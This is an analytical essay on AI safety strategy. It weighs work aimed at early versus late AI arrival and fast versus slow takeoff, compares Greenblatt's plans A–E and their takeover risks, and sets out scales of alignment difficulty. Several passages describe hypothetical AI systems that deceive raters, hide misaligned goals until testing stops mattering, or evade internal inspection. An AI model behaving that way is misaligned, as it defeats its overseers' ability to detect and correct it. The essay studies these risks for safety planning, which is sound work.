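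Greenblatt replied in the comments on the Forethought essay that most people, or at least most of the field's talent, should focus on early arrival. He gives early arrival a high probability and thinks work aimed at it has more leverage, not only because it is neglected. Such work is easier to target because less will have changed by the time AI arrives. He also believes most projects achieve more when the risk is higher, though he says this depends on his views about the risk and about which projects are best. He expects people to think better about concrete, nearby events than about distant ones. Finally, he thinks work aimed at early arrival is more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late arrival is if AI comes early.

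When Ord discussed the question again in July, he agreed that work on early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, and covers the period when society is least prepared. But he wouldn't tell everybody to choose projects that bring results in the next year or two. The chance that AI arrives before a five-year project is finished might reduce the project's expected value by a fifth, or even half, but that matters little if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as a quicker one. He added that people dread feeling like a "chump" when events overtake years of their work, but that feeling this way doesn't mean they chose badly.

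Suppose that a quick project does three times as much good if AI arrives within five years as it does otherwise, and that a five-year project is worthless if AI comes first. At Ord's one-in-five chance of early arrival, the slow project has to be 1.75 times as valuable under late arrival as the quick one, up from 1.25 times if the quick project did equal good in both cases. At Greenblatt's even odds, it has to be four times as valuable, up from twice. A slow project with a tenfold advantage is therefore worth starting on either estimate, but one with a twofold advantage is worth starting only on Ord's. The two could agree that an important institution is worth founding and still disagree about whether many ordinary doctorates are worth starting.

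Another commenter on Ord's essay doubted that the field was hedging well against early arrival. The commenter wrote that many people research problems other than alignment on the assumption that there is plenty of time, and that almost none of them ask how anyone would solve those problems if there weren't. This complicates Ord's worry about a field-wide bet, because technical researchers could be overcommitted to early arrival while people studying the longer-term effects of AI neglect it.

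The counterargument Greenblatt is most sympathetic to also concerns those longer-term effects. It is that a large share of safety work should go towards making the future better in cases where humans avoid an AI takeover, and that this work has more leverage if AI arrives late. He accepts neither claim, but is very uncertain about both.

### How good a future without a takeover would be

Taylor and MacAskill's note is the most detailed attempt to work out what that distinction implies. Write q for the probability of avoiding an AI takeover and V for the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one. The expected value of the future is then q × V, if a takeover counts as zero. A project can raise it in two ways:

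- Takeover impact is the increase in q multiplied by V.
- Trajectory impact is the increase in V multiplied by q.

Research that stops AI systems from seizing power mainly raises q. Work to prevent a human coup, or to help society reason well about its future, mainly raises V. People who argue about early arrival tend to compare how far q can be raised, as if V were the same whenever AI arrives. V matters because cutting takeover risk by one percentage point does less good if a few people are then likely to seize control of everything.

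The note compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development. If this happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build transformative AI in a world much like the present one. Better software will probably drive very rapid progress, and no binding international agreement will be in place. By 2035 society will have had years to get used to AI at least as capable as today's, other companies may have taken the lead, and China might be ahead. By 2045 the United States and China are about equally likely to be ahead. Taylor and MacAskill expect takeoff to be slower at the later dates.

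To estimate V, they assume that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible. They break the chance of such a future into four steps, each conditional on the earlier steps and on no takeover. In the first step, extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control approximately all the world's resources. Good-enough values would lead people to a near-best future if they reflected well. For the last step, people must avoid fixing their values too soon or being misled as they reflect, and groups with different values must strike good bargains. In each cell, Taylor's estimate comes before MacAskill's.

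| Step | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good-enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
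| Published product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor explains her figures for concentration of power in most detail. For 2027 she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, and a 22% risk of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of such an advantage, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration if it gets one. Together these give a total risk of about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table. For 2045 she gives China a 50% chance of the advantage and the United States 35%, and lowers the American coup risk to 7%. On her figures, most of the danger in 2027 comes from an American coup, while nearly all of it in 2045 comes from China.

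Taylor's published product for 2045 is wrong. Her factors are 0.75, 0.95, 0.55 and 0.40, which multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14. Her future with automation in 2035 is therefore about 75% more valuable than the one with automation in 2045, not 93% as published. Her 2027 future is about a third more valuable than her 2045 one, not 50%. MacAskill's factors for 2045 give 0.042 instead of 0.043, a difference small enough to come from rounding. The correction does not change the order of Taylor's three dates, and 2035 remains the best date for both authors.

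Their agreement about 2035 is weaker evidence than it seems, because their reasons differ. Taylor rates 2045 lower mostly because she expects more failures of reflection or bargaining, and her estimate of success at that step drops from 55% to 40%. MacAskill's estimate for that step barely changes. He rates 2045 lower mostly because he thinks people with good-enough values are less likely to hold power. In the comparison of 2035 with 2027, the risk that fewer than 20 people take over makes a difference of only 5% for Taylor and 8% for MacAskill. The steps about values and reflection matter more, although both think that power held by, say, 100 people would also make good values less likely.

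Taylor calls her numbers for the last three steps "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the last one. They first expected later arrival to lead to more valuable futures, because early arrival seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds partly because they hadn't fully appreciated how much likelier a Chinese lead becomes with time. They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 the best date. They are more confident in the general point that V matters as well as q.

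The comparison also depends heavily on the assumption that only near-best futures have much value. Under that assumption, the 2035 future is worth 31% more than the 2027 one on Taylor's factors and 56% more on MacAskill's. If futures that fall short were worth on average a tenth as much as a near-best one, those advantages would shrink to 20% and 16%, and if they were worth half as much, to 5% and 2%. Readers who place a high value on an ordinary, decent future can therefore almost ignore the difference in value between the 2027 and 2035 futures, and compare how much their work would reduce the risk of takeover in each case.

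### Why researchers and funders get different advice

Taylor and MacAskill use their rounded products to calculate how much more someone would have to achieve under early arrival to make up for the less valuable future. Cutting takeover risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario would do as much good as cutting it by one point in the 2035 scenario. This comparison leaves out how likely each date is, so anyone using it has to multiply by their own probabilities.

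Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once would reach that higher figure. If AI research is automated by the end of 2027, newcomers will have hardly any time to train, so people who already understand the problem will be scarce. Their work could easily be 50% more useful than in 2035, when many others will have learned to do it.

Taylor and MacAskill advise funders, by contrast, to concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. Investments in AI companies may make the safety community rich, but it would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027, because new organisations need staff and managers who can't be found in a few months. By 2035 funders will have had time to build up gradually. Slower takeoff would also make them more likely to have a long period in which they could pay for controlled AI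 systems of roughly human ability to do safety research. Once an AI can do a job, a funder can buy as many copies as it can afford, without recruiting or training anyone.

Their reasoning applies best to very large funders, who have to find uses for tens of billions of dollars. Someone with $200,000 to give only has to find one good team that can start work next month. If such a team exists and lacks money, the donor is in much the same position as the experienced researcher. The advice for researchers doesn't apply to all of them either, since a new graduate who needs three years of training can't help much in 2027.

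The case for aiming at later dates is stronger for work that improves the future in other ways. Taylor and MacAskill think humanity is more likely to avoid an AI takeover if AI arrives late, because more people will have worked on the problem and a slower takeoff gives them more time to use weaker, trusted systems to check stronger ones. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% in the 2027 scenario and 80% in the 2045 scenario. A project that would improve a takeover-free future by the same amount in either scenario is then worth a third more in 2045. They give one serious reason to expect the opposite, which is that today's models gain a deep understanding of human values by learning from human writing, and a different kind of AI in 2045 might not.

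They can't tell whether people could improve the future by the same amount at each date. People would have more knowledge and money by 2045, but less influence over the leading projects. They therefore only tentatively recommend aiming this work at dates around 2045, and they do so because the chance of survival is higher.

### Weighting the important decisions

Levin, who works at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), combines probability and leverage differently. *Timelines to what?* (2026) argues that people planning their careers should ask when the most important decisions about AI will be made, instead of when AI will reach some level of ability. Those decisions are spread over many years. Some have probably been made already, and if humanity avoids disaster, some of the most important will come afterwards, when people decide what to use AI for.

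The two approaches give noticeably different dates. Levin largely defers to Greenblatt on timelines, so he estimates about a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated by September 2028, and a 50% chance by March 2031. Yet Greenblatt, in conversation with Levin, endorsed putting only 15% of decision importance before 2029 and 40% after 2036. Levin then multiplies the importance of each period by an estimate of leverage and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

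| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Product | Share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The adjustment changes the years after 2036 from the most heavily weighted period to the least. Relative to the importance of the decisions, an hour of work before 2029 counts nine times as much as an hour after 2036.

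Levin tests the method on someone deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make the person 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. With a single forecast of transformative AI at the end of 2033, the two options tie. Starting work now gives seven years of ordinary impact, and taking the degree gives five years at 1.4 times that impact, which also comes to seven.

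Weighting the years by decision importance slightly favours the degree. Someone who goes straight to work is present for all the decisions up to 2036, which are worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points. The student misses the first 15 points but is 1.4 times as effective for the other 45, which gives 63. The leverage-adjusted shares favour working now, which scores about 87 against about 61 for the degree. Levin is on leave from a master's course and says he probably won't go back.

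The multipliers are much less reliable than this arithmetic. Levin took them from a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, by "crudely repurposing the median answers to a slightly different question". He says they may be totally wrong, though he finds the arguments for larger ratios about as good as those for smaller ones. For this choice, however, they could be far too high without changing the answer. The years after 2036 affect both options equally, so only the multiplier for the years before 2029 matters, and working now is better if that multiplier is above 1.2. Ord's forecast gives roughly a 10% chance of transformative AI before 2029 and, by interpolation, about 34% from then to the end of 2036. If those figures are used in place of decision importance, the threshold rises only to about 1.4.

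Taylor and MacAskill's estimates lower the multiplier, but not enough to make the degree better than going straight to work. If Levin's factor of 3 describes only how far a person can reduce the risk of takeover, and the future in the 2027 scenario is also less valuable by the ratios that Taylor and MacAskill's factors imply, then leverage before 2029 is between 1.9 and 2.3 times as high as in the following eight years. With the matching correction for the years after 2036, the share of weight before 2029 falls from 44% to between 35% and 40%.

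A bigger payoff can change the answer even with Levin's original multipliers. The two-year degree would be worth taking if it more than doubled a person's yearly impact instead of raising it by 40%. Someone who does nothing useful until 2033 but then has ten times the impact (Todd's figure for investing in a career or an organisation) scores 200 in the table's product column up to the end of 2036, against 90 for someone who works at an ordinary level throughout. Levin's weights therefore count strongly against modest improvements that take two years, but they are compatible with Ord's advice not to give up a rare chance to build something over a decade.

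Levin thinks long-term research is a worse bet than the degree in his example. A graduate can use most of what they have learned whenever AI arrives. Someone researching how to handle transformative AI in 2045 must guess what the technology and politics will look like, and many others will have time to study the same scenario. Still, he doesn't advise everyone to drop such work, and he isn't sure that the AI safety field's current division of effort is far from what his weights imply.

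## Fast and slow takeoff: technical work against governance

A public policy graduate can do the most good if governments still have time to act once they see the danger, which depends on takeoff speed as well as timelines. Suppose AI reaches roughly human ability in 2040 and far exceeds it within three months. Forecasters would have warned governments many years ahead, but governments mostly respond to events, and they would have only three months to do so.

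### Why most governance work needs a slow takeoff

Regulation usually begins when something alarms voters and legislators. Somebody drafts a bill, the legislature passes it, and an agency hires staff and writes rules. A treaty takes longer, because each country also needs a way to check that the others are complying. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander estimates that equipment for monitoring what happens inside data centres would take one or two years to get ready. He thinks even a nimble, competent government would struggle if AI transformed the world over a year or two.

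*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, has a branch in which companies race at almost full speed. In this branch, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), AI automates coding in early 2030 and reaches superintelligence in early 2031. If a government waited until AI had automated coding to order the monitoring equipment, Alexander's estimate implies that the equipment would be ready when superintelligence arrived or up to a year later.

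American state laws show how long the later steps can take. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for such reports and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the governor signed it in July 2026 but that the audits start only in 2028.

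Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) covers three major proposals, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it at the end of 2027, they would start in mid-2029.

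That may be too late. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Levin uses Greenblatt's forecast of about a one-in-three chance of full automation by mid-2029. In a post setting out two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by that year, which is when the first Illinois audits take place. Still, like Ord's book, a good bill can be worthwhile despite a one-in-three chance of coming too late.

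A law already in force also has to keep pace with AI progress. In the racing branch of *AI 2040*, AI software research runs 250 times as fast as today by late 2030. At that speed, about ten years of progress at today's pace would happen within California's 15-day reporting window, and about two years' worth within New York's 72 hours. The whole takeoff might happen between two annual audits.

### Governance that can work in a fast takeoff

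Company policy avoids most of these delays. A few executives can decide, on evidence the public hasn't seen, that no new model will help with research until it passes certain tests. Delaney argues that governance work inside AI developers can matter even if very little time remains, while Chinese domestic policy and the policies of middle powers matter more on medium and longer timelines. He thinks work on US government policy is useful on nearly all timelines.

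The main weakness of company policy is competition. A company with a four-month lead can't pause for a year without being overtaken, however worried its leaders are.

Governments can also prepare powers in advance. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) argues that the US government could already make companies slow down, even with little time to set up the rules, but that preparation would make this cheaper and more effective. The simplest measure would be to make companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, which would leave none for training new models. By Hamamoto's account, *AI 2040* also points out that the government already has strong powers over AI firms under the Defense Production Act and export controls.

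Another of the group's proposals works unusually well as a hedge. It would let companies use AI to conduct or assist AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would slow research a great deal if AI is improving fast, but very little if AI is improving slowly, because a nine-month-old model would then be almost as good as a new one. People who doubt that takeoff will be fast would therefore expect to give up little by accepting it. A fixed limit on research computing is less well suited to a fast takeoff, because most of the extra time it provides comes while AI is still relatively weak.

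Preparation can begin before anyone agrees on how fast takeoff will be. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, proposes a registry of who owns advanced chips and where they are, and equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Fitting the equipment would take a few thousand vetted installers and auditors, who would need training beforehand. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* suggests that legislators require companies to have different plans for different takeoff speeds.

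Someone still has to use these powers in time. They also create a danger, because a president who can halt one company's research can favour another's. The AI Futures Project says its most flexible proposal, in which outside assessors judge how much risk each company is taking, is especially vulnerable to this. A government could bend those judgements against a firm it disliked, whereas a limit on computing would apply equally to every frontier company.

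### The 2014 argument

The idea that technical research and governance should prepare for different takeoff speeds dates back to at least 2014, when Cotton-Barratt and Ord compared slow takeoffs, which last years or decades, with fast ones, which last months, weeks or days. They thought a slow takeoff was more likely to go well, mainly because people would do far more safety work. Society might come to treat AI as seriously as climate change, and total safety work might grow hundreds of times over.

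That work would also be better directed, because researchers during a slow takeoff could study systems close to the dangerous ones, which might make their work several times more valuable. A slow takeoff would also give competitors time to catch up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord weren't sure that having many powerful AI projects would be good overall, but they thought it would make the world less vulnerable to a single system that turned against its makers.

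They concluded that technical safety researchers should mostly assume a fast takeoff because that case, like early arrival, would be more neglected. If returns to research are logarithmic and a slow takeoff brings a hundred times as much total work, an extra unit of research does a hundred times as much good in a fast takeoff. If the stakes are equal, researchers should then focus on a fast takeoff unless its probability is below about 1%. If value instead rises with the square root of effort, the advantage is tenfold and the threshold is about 9%.

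Recent estimates make the gap even wider. In a supplement to *AI 2040* that Hamamoto summarises, Eli Lifland estimates that a one-year race would allow about 200 researcher-years of safety work, and a six-year managed takeoff would allow a million, or 5,000 times as many. That doesn't make every present project 5,000 times as useful in a race, because a tired safety team with a few months left may have no use for most of what researchers have written.

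On strategy, by contrast, Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised campaigners, funders and governments not to assume a fast takeoff, because those groups' choices affect which kind happens. They said these groups should generally push for a slow takeoff when they have any influence over the speed.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrated the difference with neuromorphic AI, which copies the structure of the brain. Such a system would probably be hard to understand and control, so building it would be bad if takeoff were fast. People worried about AI had opposed it for that reason. But its opacity might also make it harder for the system to improve itself quickly, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Someone who assumed a fast takeoff would overlook this benefit. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also saw a risk that so many warnings about self-improving AI might encourage someone to build it.

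### When the work changes the odds

The rule for dividing effort between worlds treats the probability of each world as fixed. That is reasonable for a researcher testing a model, but it leaves out the main purpose of a treaty campaign, which is to change those probabilities.

Let p be the probability of a fast takeoff, f the risk of catastrophe if it is fast, and s the risk if it is slow. Total risk is then

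R = p × f + (1 − p) × s

and small changes in the three quantities change it by

ΔR = p × Δf + (1 − p) × Δs + (f − s) × Δp

A fixed-probability rule includes the first two terms and omits the third. Suppose p is 60%, f is 50% and s is 20%, which gives a total risk of 38%. A technical project would cut the risk in a fast takeoff from 50% to 46%, reducing total risk by 2.4 percentage points. A governance project would cut the risk in a slow takeoff from 20% to 18%, reducing total risk by 0.8 points. A funder who treats the odds as fixed will think the technical project is three times as good.

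If the governance project also lowers the chance of a fast takeoff from 60% to 55%, total risk falls by 2.4 points to 35.6%, the same reduction as from the technical project. With any larger shift, the governance project reduces risk more. Doing both reduces risk by 4.6 points, slightly less than the 4.8-point sum of the separate reductions, because making takeoff slower reduces risk slightly less once researchers have made a fast takeoff safer.

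Technical work can also change p, sometimes in the wrong direction. The AI Futures Project modelled a rule that would reserve a quarter of companies' computing power for safety research. It assumed that this research would also advance capabilities, by as much as spending another 5% of computing power on them directly.

The hard part is estimating Δp. Nobody can tell how much one Senate briefing changed the odds of an agreement, whereas researchers can often tell whether a new test works.

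### Greenblatt's five plans

Fast and slow are crude categories, and the time available for safety work will depend largely on what governments and companies do. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) distinguishes five cases by the amount of political will. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of careful development. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years, and in Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety. In Plan D, a small team has a limited share of its company's computing power, and in Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

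Greenblatt also co-wrote, with five others, *AI 2040*, which uses the same letters with slightly different meanings. For example, its Plan B includes sabotage of Chinese AI projects, and a separate Plan C+ covers domestic regulation. The entries below combine Greenblatt's 2025 figures for A and E with his 2026 figures for C and D, and add Lifland's estimates. The last column gives the range of odds from five of the scenario's authors.

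| Plan | What safety work gets | Takeover risk (Greenblatt) | Takeover risk (Lifland) | Odds of happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | About ten years, by international agreement | 7% | 28% | 3–15% |
| B | One to three years, through the US government | – | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | At least two months, through domestic regulation | – | 55% | 8–25% |
| C | Two to nine months of a company's lead | 20% | 60% | 10–20% |
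| D | A small team inside a company | 45% | 75% | 25–50% |
| E | Almost nothing | 75% | – | – |

The figures from *AI 2040* come from Hamamoto's summary. 80,000 Hours gives somewhat higher odds, of 5–20%, for Plan A or something like it.

Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go towards Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. One way to test this is to compare the reduction in risk from making a likely plan go better with the reduction from making a safer plan more likely.

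In 2026 he gave Plan D a 28% chance. A project that cut the takeover risk under Plan D from 45% to 40% would therefore reduce total risk by 1.4 percentage points. Campaigners would have to move 3.7 points of probability from Plan D to Plan A to do as much good. None of the five authors gives Plan A more than 15%, so this would raise its odds by at least a quarter, and would more than double the odds given by the most pessimistic author. A few dozen good researchers with access to a leading company might manage the cut in risk under Plan D, but making Plan A that much more likely probably needs a national political movement. On these figures, Greenblatt's conclusion looks right for people who can work in the companies or closely with them.

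His 7% for Plan A may also be too low. *AI 2040* gives individual estimates of 19–30% for the takeover risk under that plan. At 19%, campaigners would have to shift 5.4 points from Plan D to Plan A, which strengthens his case.

Kokotajlo's estimates support the opposite conclusion. He gives Plan D a 30% chance and a takeover risk of 90%, so cutting that risk by five points would reduce total risk by 1.5 points. Shifting 2.1 to 2.5 points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would achieve the same reduction, depending on where the risk under Plan A falls in the authors' range. Shifting probability from Plan D to Plan C instead would take 7.5 points, because he thinks Plan C still carries a risk of about 70%.

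Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well a worried company could do with a few months' lead. Greenblatt puts the chance of takeover in that case at about one in five, while Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, the lead author of *AI 2040*, put it at about seven in ten. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises a plan by Greenblatt and Larsen for a company in this position, accepts that takeover is arguably the most likely outcome.

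Greenblatt's figures suggest an easier opportunity at the bottom of the scale. Moving one point of probability from Plan E to Plan D reduces total risk by 0.3 points, slightly more than moving it from D to C. This could mean persuading a careless company to pay for a small safety team and give it some computing power, which doesn't require Congress or China to agree. Greenblatt, however, says the priority under Plan E is to raise political will.

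All these comparisons assume that moving to a safer plan reduces risk by the full difference between the plans, which probably overstates the benefit. Governments are most likely to accept Plan A if they have seen clear evidence of danger and trust each other enough to negotiate, and both conditions would make the world safer even without the plan. A campaign that won an agreement without either condition would reduce risk by less.

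### The case for raising political will

*AI 2040* recommends Plan A even though its authors think Plan D is the most likely. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to declare their advanced chips and pause new training. Development resumes in the open in 2030 and stops again in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts in every field. Researchers then use those systems to work on alignment, and development towards superintelligence resumes in 2040.

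Kokotajlo wants that much time mainly because developers may not be able to see their mistakes. A capable system with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to, so developers might have to stop several times and retrain it to find and fix the problem. He told 80,000 Hours that this would probably take more than a year, and that human researchers alone might need more than a decade.

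The extra time could also improve a future without a takeover, a benefit that Taylor and MacAskill count separately. Lifland gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding takeover and a 42% chance of a great future. The figures for Plan D are 25% and 10%. If a takeover rules out a great future, these figures imply that the chance of a great future given no takeover is about 58% under Plan A and 40% under Plan D.

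Plan A can still be worth working on despite its low odds, because political will can change quickly. Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change comes in a crisis and favors whoever has a plausible plan ready. In July 2026, according to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. A detailed plan for verifying an agreement may have almost no use for years and then become very useful within a month.

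Waiting also makes an agreement harder to reach. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe that the agreement they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would work technically if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They also say the political will for it doesn't yet exist. Marsh points out that China is building its own chip supply chain and that there is more computing power to track every year. A slow takeoff gives diplomats more time, but verification gets harder the longer they wait.

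An agreement that collapses could leave the world worse off. Arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades before the last one expired in 2026, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Kokotajlo warns that if a pause on AI broke down, companies might resume the race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power, making takeoff faster than if nobody had paused. A campaign for a weak treaty could therefore increase the chance of a very fast takeoff. Plan A tries to prevent this by making data centres built under the deal easy to destroy if it fails, for instance with switches that the rival country controls.

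Kokotajlo now favours the easier approach of starting with domestic regulation. The United States would regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. The AI Futures Project argues that this would slow China too, since Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to copy. In the group's example, which uses illustrative numbers, domestic regulation cuts takeover risk from 75% to around 40% while the United States stays ahead.

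Lifland's estimates are less hopeful. He estimates that moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to domestic regulation reduces total risk by 0.2 points, while moving it to Plan A reduces risk by 0.47 points. Domestic regulation is therefore the better target for campaigners if the same effort would shift about two and a half times as much probability to it as to Plan A. That seems quite likely, because a domestic law doesn't need Chinese consent. It might also lead to Plan A later.

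The loudest objection to Plan A, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so there is no reason to pay a high price to slow it down. A sceptic commenting on Astral Codex Ten offered a compromise. They would support some international agreement if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10% or put more than 20% of workers out of a job. (They would also accept a security threat far worse than any so far.)

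The economic tests would work in a slow takeoff, when growth and unemployment would rise years before AI became uncontrollable. They could fail in a fast takeoff because, as Kokotajlo complains, AI companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's. A better trigger would be how much AI speeds up AI research, but outsiders can measure that only if companies give them access.

Another commenter quoted a warning from people who regard AI as a normal technology. They warned that some policies help in one scenario but do harm in another. Keeping powerful models in few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but would mostly concentrate the market if AI develops gradually. Spreading open models has the opposite effect. According to the same passage, more transparency reduces risk in both cases, so it is a safer choice for a government that doesn't know how fast takeoff will be.

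## Easy, hard and impossible alignment

Transparency may help whether takeoff is fast or slow, but few alignment techniques help both when alignment is easy and when it is hard. If alignment is hard, a technique that would have made AI trustworthy in the easy case may only make it look trustworthy, and companies may then build dangerous systems sooner.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes the difficulty of building safe advanced AI as a spectrum from very easy to impossible, and divides it into three scenarios.

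In the optimistic scenario, the techniques developers had in 2023 are largely enough for alignment. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. Another is Constitutional AI, in which an AI does much of the rating by applying written principles. The main dangers are then misuse, automation and shifts in power between countries. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so developers should not build one.

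Anthropic said its work would depend on the scenario. If alignment is easy, its safety research matters less, and it might turn to helping policymakers with the wider effects of AI. In the intermediate scenario, it would identify dangers and spread safe ways of training models. It expected to make progress at the easier end of that scenario by refining methods like Constitutional AI. At the harder end, it thought the most promising approach was mechanistic interpretability, working out what computations a neural network performs. In the pessimistic scenario, it would collect evidence that safety techniques can't prevent a catastrophe, and warn governments and others so that they could stop dangerous development.

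The company called this a portfolio approach, but it aimed mainly at the intermediate scenario, where it thought research was most likely to change the outcome. It also made finding out which scenario is real one of its top priorities.

That is difficult because the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful AI exists. A model that behaves well on every test may share its developers' aims, or it may only be pretending to. Suppose a developer gives the pessimistic scenario a 20% chance. She expects a new model to pass her tests with 95% probability if alignment is easy and 90% if it is hard, because a deceptive model would recognise most of the tests. If the model passes, her estimate should fall only from 20% to 19%. If interpretability let her catch half of the deceptive models that now pass, a pass would lower her estimate to 11%, and a failure would raise it to 73%.

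Anthropic hasn't obviously changed its mind since. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) is Evan Hubinger's public version of a document he wrote for colleagues at the company, where he leads an alignment team. He thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but is still very worried about later ones. He uses a chart by Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, that compares the difficulty of alignment with that of other feats, such as building a steam engine, landing on the Moon and solving P versus NP, one of the hardest problems in computer science. Hubinger says that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can detect, alignment is no harder than building a steam engine, and he expects them to succeed. But he thinks it could easily be as hard as landing on the Moon, and that researchers haven't seen much evidence against this.

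### Ten levels of difficulty

Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) turns Olah's chart into a more exact scale. It defines each level by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, and the techniques mostly build on the ones before.

| Level | What would be enough | What goes wrong without it, or remains a danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, without plainly bad goals | Misuse and recklessness |
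| 2–3 | Feedback from people, then from AI applying principles | Systems pursue crude substitutes for what people want |
| 4–5 | Supervision with AI help, then AI research into better supervision | Systems learn to deceive the people who rate them |
| 6 | Supervision that also looks inside the model | Deception survives even perfect feedback on behaviour |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems | Systems evade inspection of their internal workings |
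| 8 | A theory worked out in advance | A sudden jump in ability defeats earlier methods |
| 9 | Something other than deep learning | Nobody can align deep learning systems |
| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible in principle |

Levels 1 to 3 correspond to Anthropic's optimistic scenario. Levels 4 to 7 fall within its intermediate scenario, since feedback on behaviour is no longer enough but researchers can still learn from experiments. Levels 8 to 10 are close to the pessimistic one, at least for a company with little time.

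Martin suspects the steps aren't equal, with big jumps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8. The difficulty level can also rise as AI improves. He thought GPT-4, the leading model in 2023, plausibly needed techniques from level 2 or 3, which was about what developers were using. He thought its successor might need level 5. On this view, safety researchers have to keep their methods ahead of what the newest models need.

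How far ahead depends on what people need an aligned AI to do. A technique that works on systems of any intelligence would be enough, but a weaker one may also be enough if it can align an AI capable of reducing the remaining danger. Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has argued for aiming at a system just good enough to automate alignment research. Two researchers could therefore agree about how models behave but disagree about the level, because one thinks a modest, trustworthy AI could do the rest of the work.

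The best mix of safety work depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, misuse is a relatively bigger problem, because criminals and governments will have obedient systems and there are fewer other risks to worry about. Martin would then move resources towards misuse, economic disruption and geopolitics. At intermediate levels of difficulty, he wants more work on supervision and interpretability, and governance that gives the leading projects time to use the results. If alignment is very hard, he wants rigorous tests of frontier systems, mainly to persuade people to stop building them.

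### Techniques that can backfire

An alignment technique can be worse than doing nothing. By contrast, a research field that takes ten years to build is no use if transformative AI arrives in two, but it probably does no harm, so the person who chose it loses only what they could have done instead. The rule for logarithmic returns also assumes that work does no harm, since it treats extra effort in any world as adding at least a little value.

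An alignment technique that falls short will still make a model appear aligned for a while. It will often make the model more useful too, so companies can sell it, earn more and build its successor sooner. Training on human feedback did all of this for chatbots. This is excellent news if alignment difficulty is at level 2, but if it is at level 6, the same work has hidden a problem and made it arrive sooner.

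Suppose a project to improve human feedback would cut the risk of an AI takeover by two percentage points if alignment is easy, but raise it by one point if alignment is hard. The project reduces risk on average only for someone who gives easy alignment more than a one-in-three chance. A researcher who puts that chance at 50% expects the project to cut risk by half a point, while a colleague who puts it at 20% expects it to add 0.4 points. If they disagreed about timelines instead, each might find the other's project somewhat wasteful, but a disagreement about alignment difficulty gives the more pessimistic colleague reason to want the project stopped.

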